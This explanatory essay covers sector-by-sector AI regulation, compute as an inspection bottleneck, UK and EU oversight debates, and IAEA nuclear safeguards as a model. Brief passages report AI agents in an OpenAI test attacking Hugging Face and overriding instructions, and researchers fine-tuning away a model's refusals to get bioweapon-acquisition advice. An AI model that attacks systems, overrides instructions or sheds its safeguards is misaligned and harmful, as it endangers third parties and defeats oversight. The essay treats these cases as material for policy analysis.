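# Stove-piped regulation of AI and the search for a point where AI development can be inspected

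## What is stove-piped regulation, and what would an inspection bottleneck be?

Stove-piped regulation divides oversight of a technology among separate sectors or agencies, each with its own rules and little exchange with the others. For example, one agency licenses medicines, another certifies aircraft, and a third supervises banks. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this arrangement because a hospital, an airline and a bank can all use the same general-purpose model, yet none of their regulators oversees how the developer builds it. Critics of the sectoral approach therefore look for a bottleneck, which is a step or input that every relevant AI project needs and that an overseer can observe or withhold. Enriched uranium serves this purpose for nuclear inspectors. Specialists disagree about whether AI has a bottleneck.

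### Where the word comes from

Merriam-Webster's *Stovepiped* defines the adjective as "isolated in a way that hinders communication and cooperation with others" and dates it to 1988. A stovepipe is the metal tube that carries smoke away from a stove along one fixed path. American business writers borrowed the word to describe companies whose departments kept to narrow duties and a set chain of command. Word Spy's *stovepipe organization*, an entry in a dictionary of new words, traces that phrase to a 1991 logistics magazine.

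Intelligence officers used the word too. Zimmer (2005), in *to "stovepipe"*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, quotes a New York Times column of July 1995 in which William Safire called "stovepiping" espionage jargon for sending compartmentalised data straight to the top, without vetting by other agencies or coordination with the police. A year later *IC21*, a review of the American intelligence agencies by the staff of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, reported that managers ran each type of collection (human sources, intercepted signals, images) largely apart from the rest. The managers competed for money, often for bureaucratic reasons, and it was hard to judge what the agencies needed as a whole. Analysts also suffered, because a spy's report should prompt a photograph to confirm it, and the staff found very little of that cooperation. They wanted one office to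 direct all collection and a single agency for the technical kinds.

Some organisations stove-pipe their work on purpose. At Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War, people in one hut did not know what those in the next were doing, so a leak from one hut could not expose the others.

The clearest older example in regulation is pollution control. The US Environmental Protection Agency developed with separate programmes for air, land and water, and the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Studies Addressing EPA's Organizational Structure* (2006) reported that some scholars and practitioners wanted major reform of that fragmented structure. According to an article in Resources, *Thoughts on the Future of Environmental Regulation Approaching Integration*, separate programmes are a problem because most pollutants travel from one medium to another, and a polluter can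 dispose of almost any of them in several. For example, a factory that keeps a chemical out of the air still has to dispose of it on land or in water.

AI regulation is stove-piped when, for example, a medical regulator writes rules for AI in medicine and a financial regulator writes rules for AI in lending, but neither learns much from the other about a model they both have to deal with. Writers on AI policy also call this approach sectoral, vertical or context-specific. Those names are more neutral, since agencies that divide the work by sector can still share what they find. The opposite is horizontal regulation, which applies one set of rules to the technology across all sectors. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) places the European Union, Canada and Brazil on the horizontal side and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Switzerland on the vertical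 side.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked US senators for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. An opinion piece in The Hill responded to calls for a new regulator by arguing for sectoral regulation. It said Congress should make every agency an AI agency because, for example, the Federal Railroad Administration already knows railways and a new body would not.

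### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides its life cycle into development and deployment. A finer division helps here because different overseers have access to different stages.

Developers first need chips and data. They use thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres with their own cooling and heavy power supply. The processing power these chips provide is called compute. Some of the largest companies own their chips, but most developers rent them from cloud providers, which outside China are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Developers also gather enormous amounts of text, images and code, much of it from the internet, and pay people to label some of it.

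Engineers then design the model and train it. For a language model, this means the model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The program repeats this across all the data. The resulting numbers are the weights, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Developers measure the amount of computation used in training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

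US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025, gives a sense of the scale. It required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

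After the main training run, developers train the model further by showing it examples of good answers, or by having people rate its answers and training it towards the higher-rated ones. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that this stage typically took much less compute than the main run.

The developer's own staff can now use the model, before or without any public release. This internal deployment gets less attention than release, but Sastry and colleagues warn that some risks may be worse at this stage, because a model running inside a company with poor security could reach private code and even its own weights.

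A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions, so it can still change the model or cut a customer off. Or it can publish the weights, making the system an open-weight model. Anyone can then download it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, perhaps a few dozen chips according to a 2024 estimate by Sastry and colleagues.

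Other firms then adapt the model. A software company might train it a little further on medical records, add a user interface and access controls, and sell it to hospitals as a tool that summarises patients' histories. A medical regulator has no obvious reason to examine the tool until a hospital buys it, and by then two companies have made most of the decisions that shaped it.

Outsiders can check this process in several ways. Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model with a certain amount of compute and that the model cannot help anyone break into a power company's network. An evaluation tests the model itself, for example by giving it hacking problems and counting how many it solves. An audit is an independent check of the developer's claims or conduct against a standard. An auditor might check whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. In an inspection,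 an outside body looks directly at sites, equipment, records or staff, for example by visiting the data centre to count the chips. Verification is the broader term for how one party confirms that another is following agreed rules, and it may use all of these methods.

A government can provide for the evaluation of AI models without inspection rights or licensing. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes an American executive order of June 2026 under which developers may share models with federal evaluators. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not mandate licensing or approval before release. It also gives nobody a right to inspect.

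### Regulating use and regulating development

Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, complains that the phrase "regulate AI" conflates two projects that differ greatly in feasibility. The first is to regulate use, meaning how employers, lenders, doctors, police forces and carmakers apply AI systems. Governments already do this, and he thinks it workable. The second is to regulate development, meaning the research and large-scale training that produce more capable models. He sees much tighter limits on what this can achieve, because institutions in many countries do the work, researchers publish the methods and anyone can rent the computers. He worries that people use the feasibility of regulating use to argue for regulating development. Even so, policymakers increasingly look to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications, according to Arbel, Tokson and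 Lin's *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The distinction between use and development is different from the distinction between sectoral and horizontal rules. A horizontal law can cover only use, for instance by requiring every organisation to tell people when a machine has made a decision about them. Sectoral rules nearly always concern use, because a sector is where people apply a technology, and its regulator has little to regulate until someone brings a model into the sector. Internal deployment is hard to place in these categories. The developer is using the model, but often to write software or do research, which may not fall under any sectoral regulator.

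Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to regulate AI development as well as use, even if the harm comes from use. First, overseers will struggle to find every place where a model runs, because copies need little hardware and thieves can steal weights that a developer never published. Second, some harms can spread well beyond the place of use. Once a model has produced a design for a new pathogen, for example, that design can be sent anywhere. Sastry and colleagues still expect any regime to include rules on use. Both reasons apply to the most severe risks, so a reader who thinks those risks are remote will find the case for regulating development weaker.

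### Five tests for a bottleneck

An overseer who wants to reach development needs something to watch. Five tests help to judge whether a given step or input would serve.

| Test | Matching idea in the literature on compute | Example from ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Every relevant project needs it | Importance to frontier models | Nobody bakes an ordinary loaf without flour. |
| Few actors hold it | Supply chain concentration | Every driver in a village fills up at its one petrol station. |
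| An overseer can see it | Detectability | Neighbours notice a house extension going up, but not a recipe changing hands. |
| An overseer can withhold it | Excludability | A caretaker can refuse to lend the key to the hall, but nobody can take back a rumour. |
| An overseer can measure it | Quantifiability | A meter counts the electricity a household uses, but not the skill of its cook. |

The last three tests come from Sastry and colleagues, who argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. The first two come from a fourth property they list, the concentration of the supply chain, and from their separate argument that frontier models depend on compute.

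A candidate bottleneck can pass one test and still be useless because it fails another. Every baker needs flour, for example, but every grocer sells it, so an inspector looking for unlicensed bakeries would learn nothing from watching flour. Computing power is excludable because while one company runs a computation on a chip, nobody else can use that same processing power, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a user. A published algorithm isn't, because anyone who downloads the paper can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies.

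The answer to the first test depends on what counts as "relevant." The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten firms in the United States that build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. Koonin writes of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions. The figures differ partly because Carnegie counts only American firms, and partly because its proposal concerns only the most sophisticated systems, whereas Koonin includes anyone able to build a capable model with published methods. A step that catches every project in Carnegie's count may miss most of those in Koonin's, so an overseer has to decide which dangers matter before asking whether a bottleneck exists.

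A bottleneck can also be institutional. Banks need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, and Koonin points out that these dependencies give bank supervisors their leverage. A legislature could try to create a similar dependency for AI by requiring a licence. Koonin doubts this would work, because a developer that found the supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model's weights.

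Whether a bottleneck exists affects the choice between one overseer and many. If every dangerous project passes through a step that a single body can watch, that body can learn of a new model before any hospital or bank has it. If tests show that the model helps a novice attack computer networks, regulators in every sector can use that finding. The medical regulator can then spend its time on what it knows, such as whether a hospital's tool garbles a patient's history. Without such a step, each regulator encounters the model separately, late and in some adapted form, and none is responsible for examining the original.

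Sastry and colleagues think compute could give an overseer that view. Koonin holds that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to those that nuclear inspection depends on, but he would not leave oversight entirely to the separate sectors. He would have developers operating in the United States keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and let one designated government body inspect them in confidence. That body could examine developers within American jurisdiction, but without a bottleneck it might never learn of a project elsewhere.

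## Why is regulating AI sector by sector judged unworkable, and what do its defenders reply?

Few critics of sectoral regulation want to take medical AI away from medical regulators. What troubles them is that nobody has the job of examining the model inside the hospital's tool. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. One general-purpose model enters many sectors at once.
2. Training fixes much of what makes the model safe or unsafe, before any sector receives it.
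3. A sectoral agency has authority only over products or conduct in its own field.
4. Some harms belong to no sector.

If all four are true, the problem would persist even if every agency had plenty of money and excellent staff.

### Are the premises true?

One model can clearly enter many sectors, since a nurse, a lawyer and a fraudster can all use GPT-4. According to *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024), a paper from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, regulating by use still made sense around 2019, because developers built nearly all AI systems for narrow tasks. Regulators could pick out the riskiest uses and hold them to a higher standard. Plenty of AI is still narrow, though, and a program that only looks for tumours in scans probably needs only one regulator.

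The premise about training needs more qualification, because models learn to do things that nobody programmed. Arbel and colleagues point out that some of these abilities surprise even the developers. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT as a language model, and people later found that it could play chess well. A hospital can't discover such abilities by looking at a model's weights.

But Arbel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which outsiders substantially changed a model after its developer had finished with it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a model from Meta to help them obtain live 1918 influenza virus so that they could release it. Meta had trained the model, at an estimated cost of $5 million, to refuse such requests, and it refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training, and the model gave them step-by-step advice. (Arbel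 and colleagues add that the recipe isn't the hardest part of making a bioweapon.) The model's ability to give this advice came from Meta's training, but outsiders removed the refusals, so an overseer who examined developers and ignored the firms that adapt their models would miss part of the danger.

The premise about authority describes American and British law fairly well. MacCarthy (2023), in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, wrote that American agencies typically do not regulate AI systems themselves or the companies that provide general-purpose ones. At most they influence vendors indirectly, when the vendors' products are used in a regulated activity. New York City, for example, bars employers from using a hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias. British law applies mainly when someone deploys a system, according to *Wide-ranging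 AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a notice from Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights. Responsibility therefore falls more on the users of AI than on its designers.

MacCarthy also recounts an apparent exception. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT from the Italian market and gave OpenAI a list of requirements to meet, and OpenAI announced the service's return in late April. So an existing regulator got a developer to change its conduct. But data protection law covers every sector, so the case is better evidence for horizontal rules than for sectoral ones. It also concerned privacy, and the authority would have had no obvious grounds to ask whether the model could write malicious code.

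The Center for AI Policy names systems that evade human control and misuse across many fields as harms that belong to no sector. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights cited an OpenAI security incident of July 2026 as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No medical or financial regulator had a reason to be watching, because OpenAI wasn't treating patients or lending money. Criminal law forbids breaking into computers, but it doesn't assign anyone to check a developer's precautions beforehand.

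How much this premise matters depends on how likely and severe one thinks such harms are. Arbel and colleagues accept that nobody can know AI's costs or benefits with certainty, and conclude that this uncertainty favours taking precautions by regulating the technology itself during research and development. A reader who expects AI's harms to be mostly faulty decisions about patients, borrowers and job applicants has much less reason to agree.

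### One flaw in three workplaces

Suppose a developer trains a model that sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises a long document, and doesn't notice the flaw. The flaw arose after the main training run, when the people rating the model's answers preferred short, confident summaries and few checked the originals. A hospital then buys a tool that uses the model to summarise patients' histories. A bank uses the model to summarise loan applicants' files, and a software firm uses it to turn written specifications into code.

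The table gives the powers one would typically expect regulators to have, though they vary between countries.

| Workplace | What goes wrong | What a regulator can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | "Should not receive penicillin" becomes "should receive penicillin" | Reports of injured patients, and the toolmaker's documents | A recall of the tool, if the law counts it as a medical device |
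| Bank | "Has not defaulted" becomes "has defaulted" | Complaints, refused loans and the bank's records | A review of the refusals, and an end to the bank's use of the tool |
| Software firm | "Do not admit expired accounts" becomes "admit expired accounts" | Very little until an intruder gets in, because the firm has no sectoral regulator | Penalties under consumer law, if the firm misled its customers |

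To the people involved, the prescribing error, the unfair loan refusal and the security hole look like unrelated problems. The medical regulator has no reason to ask the bank's regulator about lending, and neither hears from the software firm.

Better communication would solve part of this. If all three organisations reported their incidents to a shared register and named the underlying model, somebody could spot the pattern. But none of the regulators in the table can make the developer test for the flaw before release, hand over the ratings that caused it, or retrain the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block a release they consider too risky.

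Customers might instead press the developer to fix the model. If the medical regulator recalls the tool, the toolmaker will complain to the developer, and a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repair the model for the bank and the software firm at the same time. How well this works depends on the customers' bargaining power. In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee complained that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. And if the developer has published the weights, a repair reaches only those who download the new version.

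A model might instead have no trouble with the word "not" but be extremely good at breaking into computer networks. The hospital's summaries are accurate and the bank's loans are fair, so neither regulator receives a complaint. Such a dangerous ability is harder for sectoral regulation to handle than errors in the model's ordinary work, because it may never show up in the sectors where people use the model. Errors do show up there, though late and scattered across sectors.

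### What would a single AI agency cover?

Proposals for an AI agency differ in how much of the economy the agency would oversee, and some objections from defenders of sector-by-sector regulation apply only to the broadest version.

MacCarthy describes a proposal from Anton Korinek, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, and other AI experts for an agency that would regulate only general-purpose AI systems. It would oversee developers' risk assessments, audits and safety measures, and have enforcement powers. Its staff would need exceptional skill in machine learning but little knowledge of particular industries, and they would share what they learned with specialised agencies. Medical regulators, for example, would still oversee the use of AI in hospitals. The Center for AI Policy also proposes a central regulator, which would sort models into tiers by capability and set stricter requirements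 for the more capable ones.

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* proposes an agency with a wider remit, covering consumer-facing digital platforms as well as AI services. The agency would identify a risk, bring in industry experts to help write a code of conduct, and penalise companies that broke it. MacCarthy also supports a digital regulator, but he thinks it should not supervise the providers of general-purpose AI. It should deal with AI only as it appears in social media, search and the other digital industries it oversees, much as any sectoral regulator would.

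### What the defenders reply

The fullest defence of the sectoral approach is *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, after the Senate hearing of May 2023 at which Altman called for a licensing agency. R Street first argues that legislators normally create an agency because a problem needs specialised knowledge that nobody in government has. It accepts that AI has a common core of technical knowledge and that collecting it in one place may have some advantage. But it argues that deciding how far to restrict AI in policing takes different knowledge from deciding how far to restrict it in music or games, and that dozens of agencies already have this knowledge of particular sectors.

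Christina Montgomery, who was IBM's chief privacy officer and testified at the same hearing, made a similar case in The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*. She added that a new agency would take years to set up and would complicate existing overlaps in authority. The British lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) also warn, in *AI & Human Rights*, that a single body might impose one-size-fits-all rules and lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

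These are good reasons to keep the medical regulator in charge of the hospital's tool. It knows how dangerous a missed allergy is and how often a busy doctor checks a summary against the record, and an AI agency would have to learn both. These reasons count against having one body regulate every use of AI, but they don't help anyone find the flawed ratings at the developer, because medical expertise gives the regulator no authority over the developer and little insight into training.

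Montgomery's claim that AI's risk to society occurs where the technology touches people does challenge the argument directly. If she is right, examining the model in advance achieves little, because the danger doesn't exist until somebody uses it. This is persuasive for the dropped "not", which would do no harm in a limerick, because only someone who knows the use can say what error rate is tolerable. It is much less persuasive for the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a developer's own tests. Montgomery would also give people facing important AI-influenced decisions basic information on how the model was trained and how it performs in bias tests. For a general-purpose model, the developer holds much of that information, so even her scheme would need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

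R Street also objects that an agency with jurisdiction over all uses of AI would regulate the whole economy, taking over parts of dozens of agencies and becoming, in effect, a shadow legislature. The United States has never had a regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics, and has relied on court-made law, consumer protection and competition law, and rules for particular applications. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly told the US government that a single body would be inadequate for the range of AI's applications and could gain unwarranted power over industry. This objection is strong against a general AI agency but has little force against one limited to frontier developers, which would have no say over how banks lend or hospitals prescribe.

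R Street warns about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. It thinks the danger is greatest for regulators of a single industry, because agency and industry both prefer to avoid disruption, and because established companies that help to write the rules can use them to raise their rivals' costs. A narrow agency for frontier developers would be more exposed to capture than a broad one, since it would deal with very few companies and might have to recruit from them. This is a real reason to fear that such an agency would work badly, although it does not make a medical regulator any better at examining a model.

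The defenders' other main argument is that existing law already applies to AI. R Street lists 15 cabinet agencies and 50 independent commissions, and notes that the regulators of cars, medicines and consumer products can already remove unsafe goods from the market. MacCarthy quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, telling reporters that "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books." Brookings agrees but replies that these laws date from an industrial economy, and that the FTC's main statute is from 1914.

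A recent British case supports the defenders. When Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded companies that consumer law applies in full to AI products. It also announced that Meta had amended Muse's terms to make them fairer, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The authority worked with the privacy, finance and communications regulators through a joint forum, and each issued its own statement. So AI is already regulated under existing law, and separate regulators can coordinate and influence a large developer around the time of a launch. But Meta changed its contract with consumers, and the round-up reports no change to the model. The case therefore does not refute the critics' claim that no regulator has the authority to examine a model while its developer is building it.

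Some of the defenders' points are objections to strict regulation of any kind. Cato warns that rules may be obsolete before they take effect, and prefers "soft law" (standards and guidance without legal force). R Street adds that developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so a formal assessment could be out of date before anyone finished it. It also considers audits of algorithms inherently subjective, because there is no scientifically correct way to rank accuracy against privacy or safety. A medical regulator assessing an AI tool would face these difficulties as much as an AI agency would. But they still count against the critics' alternative of overseeing development, since any overseer would have to assess models that keep changing.

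Stimson Center's *AI Regulation* (2025) defends a patchwork of flexible rules, mainly against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing American states' AI laws, so it is more about states against the federal government than about sectors. A patchwork of state laws need not be sectoral, since one state can pass a horizontal law by itself. Colorado's approach, which the essay counts as part of the patchwork, sorts AI applications into tiers of risk. The essay also argues that "AI" covers everything from chatbots to tools for designing chemical compounds, and that risks as different as mass unemployment and new bioweapons should not share a single policy framework. That is a sound argument against one law for all AI, but critics of the sectoral approach mainly worry about a few models that are each used in many fields, and the variety of AI as a whole doesn't make those models easier for a sectoral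 agency to examine.

### Designs that combine the two

Since each side is right about part of the problem, several governments and advisers have looked for ways to combine the two approaches. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed one under the Biden administration. Sectoral agencies would keep their fields, and the federal government would build "horizontal capacity" alongside them. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI*, lists three purposes for this capacity: to develop common baseline requirements, to help sectoral regulators coordinate and to address risks that cross sectors. The NTIA suggested that the government could keep registers of high-risk deployments, harmful incidents and audits, and oversee evaluation and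 certification where needed.

In the example of the dropped "not", a register of this kind could connect the hospital's injuries with the bank's refusals. Whether anyone could then act on that link would depend on legislation. Hogan Lovells notes that, according to the NTIA itself, some federal agencies may lack the legal authority to demand the necessary documents. Montgomery proposed an even weaker version, a federal centre of competence that would advise the agencies but have no regulatory role.

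The European Union's AI Act applies across sectors and sorts systems by risk, but its enforcement is still partly sectoral. A system can count as high-risk if it is part of a product that existing EU safety law covers, such as a medical device. National market surveillance authorities check compliance, and in many countries these will probably be the agencies that already supervise those products. The European Commission deals directly with the providers of general-purpose models.

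This arrangement gives the flawed model its own overseer, while people who understand medicine still examine the hospital's tool. But the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and a level of accuracy that suits a loan summary may be far too low for a prescription, so somebody has to write separate guidance for each field. Harm usually appears at the organisation that uses a system, while the developer is often the one able to fix the system. Every company in the chain could meet its own obligations and the flaw could still remain. A European AI Board helps countries coordinate with one another, but within each country the Act only tells governments to help their authorities coordinate and doesn't name an institution to do it.

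There is also little experience to judge the design by. The Stimson Center reported in 2025 that a senior European commissioner had suggested postponing parts of the Act. An amending law, in force since July 2026, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### The British dispute over a single regulator

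The United Kingdom has kept closest to the sectoral approach. Lord Harper (2026), a member of the Conservative government that set it out, told the House of Lords in June that he did not support a single AI regulator. He said existing regulators should apply common principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 regulators have remits that touch on AI, and that MPs heard in February that these regulators needed more money and closer cooperation. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only with the developers' consent.

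Lord Holmes, who has promoted his own AI bill since 2023, wrote in February 2026 that Britain could no longer accept a "partial domain-specific approach" and asked for a law that applies across sectors. His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) presents such a law as a way to help the economy as well as protect the public. In early September the Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign, called for an independent authority that could block deployments and require audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

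The Joint Committee on Human Rights followed on 14 September, calling the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and finding that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It asked for a bill that would ban some uses, require advance approval for certain high-risk systems and place duties on everyone in the supply chain, including designers. An independent statutory body would monitor AI's harms, receive complaints, set codes of practice and punish breaches. However, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). Britain already has a cross-sector privacy law and a regulator to enforce it, so this view is little guide to risks for which it has neither.

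A second committee reached a similar conclusion in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concentrates on frontier AI and identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a statutory power to examine models and insufficient controls on training and internal deployment. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, with the power to pause high-risk training and to delay or prohibit deployment, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. This proposal fits the critics' argument more closely than the human rights committee's does, because it targets the stage that sectoral agencies cannot reach. But a British regulator might be able to pause few training runs, because American and Chinese companies develop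 most of the leading models beyond Britain's jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledges.

The government has so far declined to legislate. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the government's reply to the human rights committee, also in November, did not commit it to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory footing for the AI Security Institute, though it will keep the framework under review. Around the start of December, a 10 Downing Street press release, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, announced a cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham. He warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human direction, asked developers to be transparent, and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can refuse.

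## How do inspections work for nuclear and chemical technology?

The operator of a nuclear power station in Japan or Brazil, unlike an AI developer in Britain, cannot refuse inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because both governments accepted inspections by treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has similar rights to inspect chemical plants. Both bodies oversee dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and military uses. Nuclear technology has an unusually good bottleneck for inspection, but inspectors manage with a much poorer one in the chemical industry, a large commercial industry that resembles AI more closely.

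### Why bomb material is a bottleneck

A nuclear bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them, releasing more neutrons and causing a runaway chain reaction. In practice, this is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5% uranium-235, and the IAEA classes it as highly enriched at 20% or more. Plutonium barely exists in nature but forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant then has to extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

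A government can find much of the physics of a bomb in a library, but it still has to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Enrichment is hard to inspect because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. The IAEA therefore tracks the material itself, through a system of checks known as safeguards.

Safeguards start from the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

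| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to turn it into bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for other forms | One month |
| Either of these in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
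| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA may allow itself more time to detect missing material in countries where it has already concluded that nothing is hidden. These goals matter in current disputes. In July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

The first two rows show that a government that stole plutonium metal could finish making components about three weeks before the end of the one-month goal for detecting the theft. The conversion times leave out transport and final assembly, so the actual gap is a little smaller. Safeguards still can't guarantee a warning before the bomb exists, and they work mainly by making governments expect to be caught if they cheat.

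### A safeguards cycle, step by step

A country must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build, for example, a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, long before any plutonium arrives. Inspectors later compare the finished building with the drawings, since an undeclared pipe could carry material around the measuring points. Iran has stopped applying the early-notice rule, and the IAEA's director general says this has significantly reduced the agency's ability to verify that the country's nuclear programme is peaceful.

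Once the plant is running, the operator keeps accounts of its plutonium much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock. At the end of each period, the operator measures what is there and compares it with what the books predict. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose the plant starts the year with 20 kg of plutonium, separates 800 kg and ships 790 kg. Its records should show 30 kg left. If the operator measures 27 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

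The 3 kg shortfall is well within the normal range of measurement error, so it probably isn't cause for alarm. The plutonium is in liquids and powders, some of it sticks to pipes, and no measurement is exact. For a reprocessing plant, the IAEA expects the combined error to have a standard deviation of about 1%, which here is 8 kg.

8 kg is also one significant quantity. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, which in this plant means raising an alarm only when the accounts show more than about 13 kg missing. If errors follow a bell curve and a thief takes exactly 8 kg during the year, the chance of an alarm is only about 26%. The thief would have to take about 23 kg, nearly three bombs' worth, for that chance to reach 90%, the IAEA's benchmark for a high probability of detection. The problem is worse in a larger plant, where 1% of the flow is more plutonium, but more frequent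 stocktaking helps.

Accounting works much better when the material comes in separate pieces. A power station holds its fuel in numbered assemblies, so the amount unaccounted for should be zero, and even one missing assembly needs an explanation.

Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and cameras record movements through places such as a spent-fuel pond. Without them, an operator could replace fuel with dummies after inspectors left, or borrow plutonium from another plant for the day of the count. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

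During a visit, inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, count and weigh items, and send samples to a laboratory. They also check the operator's instruments. They don't need to measure every item. If a store holds 100 drums with 1 kg of plutonium in each, a thief has to empty eight to get a significant quantity. Inspectors who measure 25 drums at random have about a 91% chance of picking at least one of the eight. They can do this calculation only because they know how much plutonium counts as a significant quantity.

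The IAEA's inspection effort is modest for a worldwide system. The agency carried out more than 3,000 verifications in 2024 at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the dust to laboratories, which can identify uranium and plutonium in particles too small to see. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 4%, a few specks enriched to 60% will contradict the declaration. It is very hard to clean a building well enough to defeat this test. The IAEA can take these samples under its ordinary agreements, but only in places its inspectors already have a right to enter.

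The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997, gives inspectors access to more places. Governments that accept it also declare sites that may hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit, usually with 24 hours' notice. In Iran, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations. The IAEA concluded that these locations were part of a structured nuclear programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. Sampling can therefore reveal past secret work, but in this case the IAEA reached its conclusion about two decades after the work had stopped.

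If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity in a country with the Protocol in force, it can conclude that all of that country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In a statement to the IAEA's board, the EU noted that the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63 others. For countries without the Protocol, the IAEA can normally confirm only that the material they declared is still in peaceful use.

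### Iraq, North Korea and Libya

All three countries had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted safeguards, and all three had secret programmes.

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha in the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been working on enrichment in other buildings at the centre and at sites it had never declared. Accounting for declared material had worked as intended, but it could not detect uranium that Iraq had never declared. This failure led directly to the Additional Protocol.

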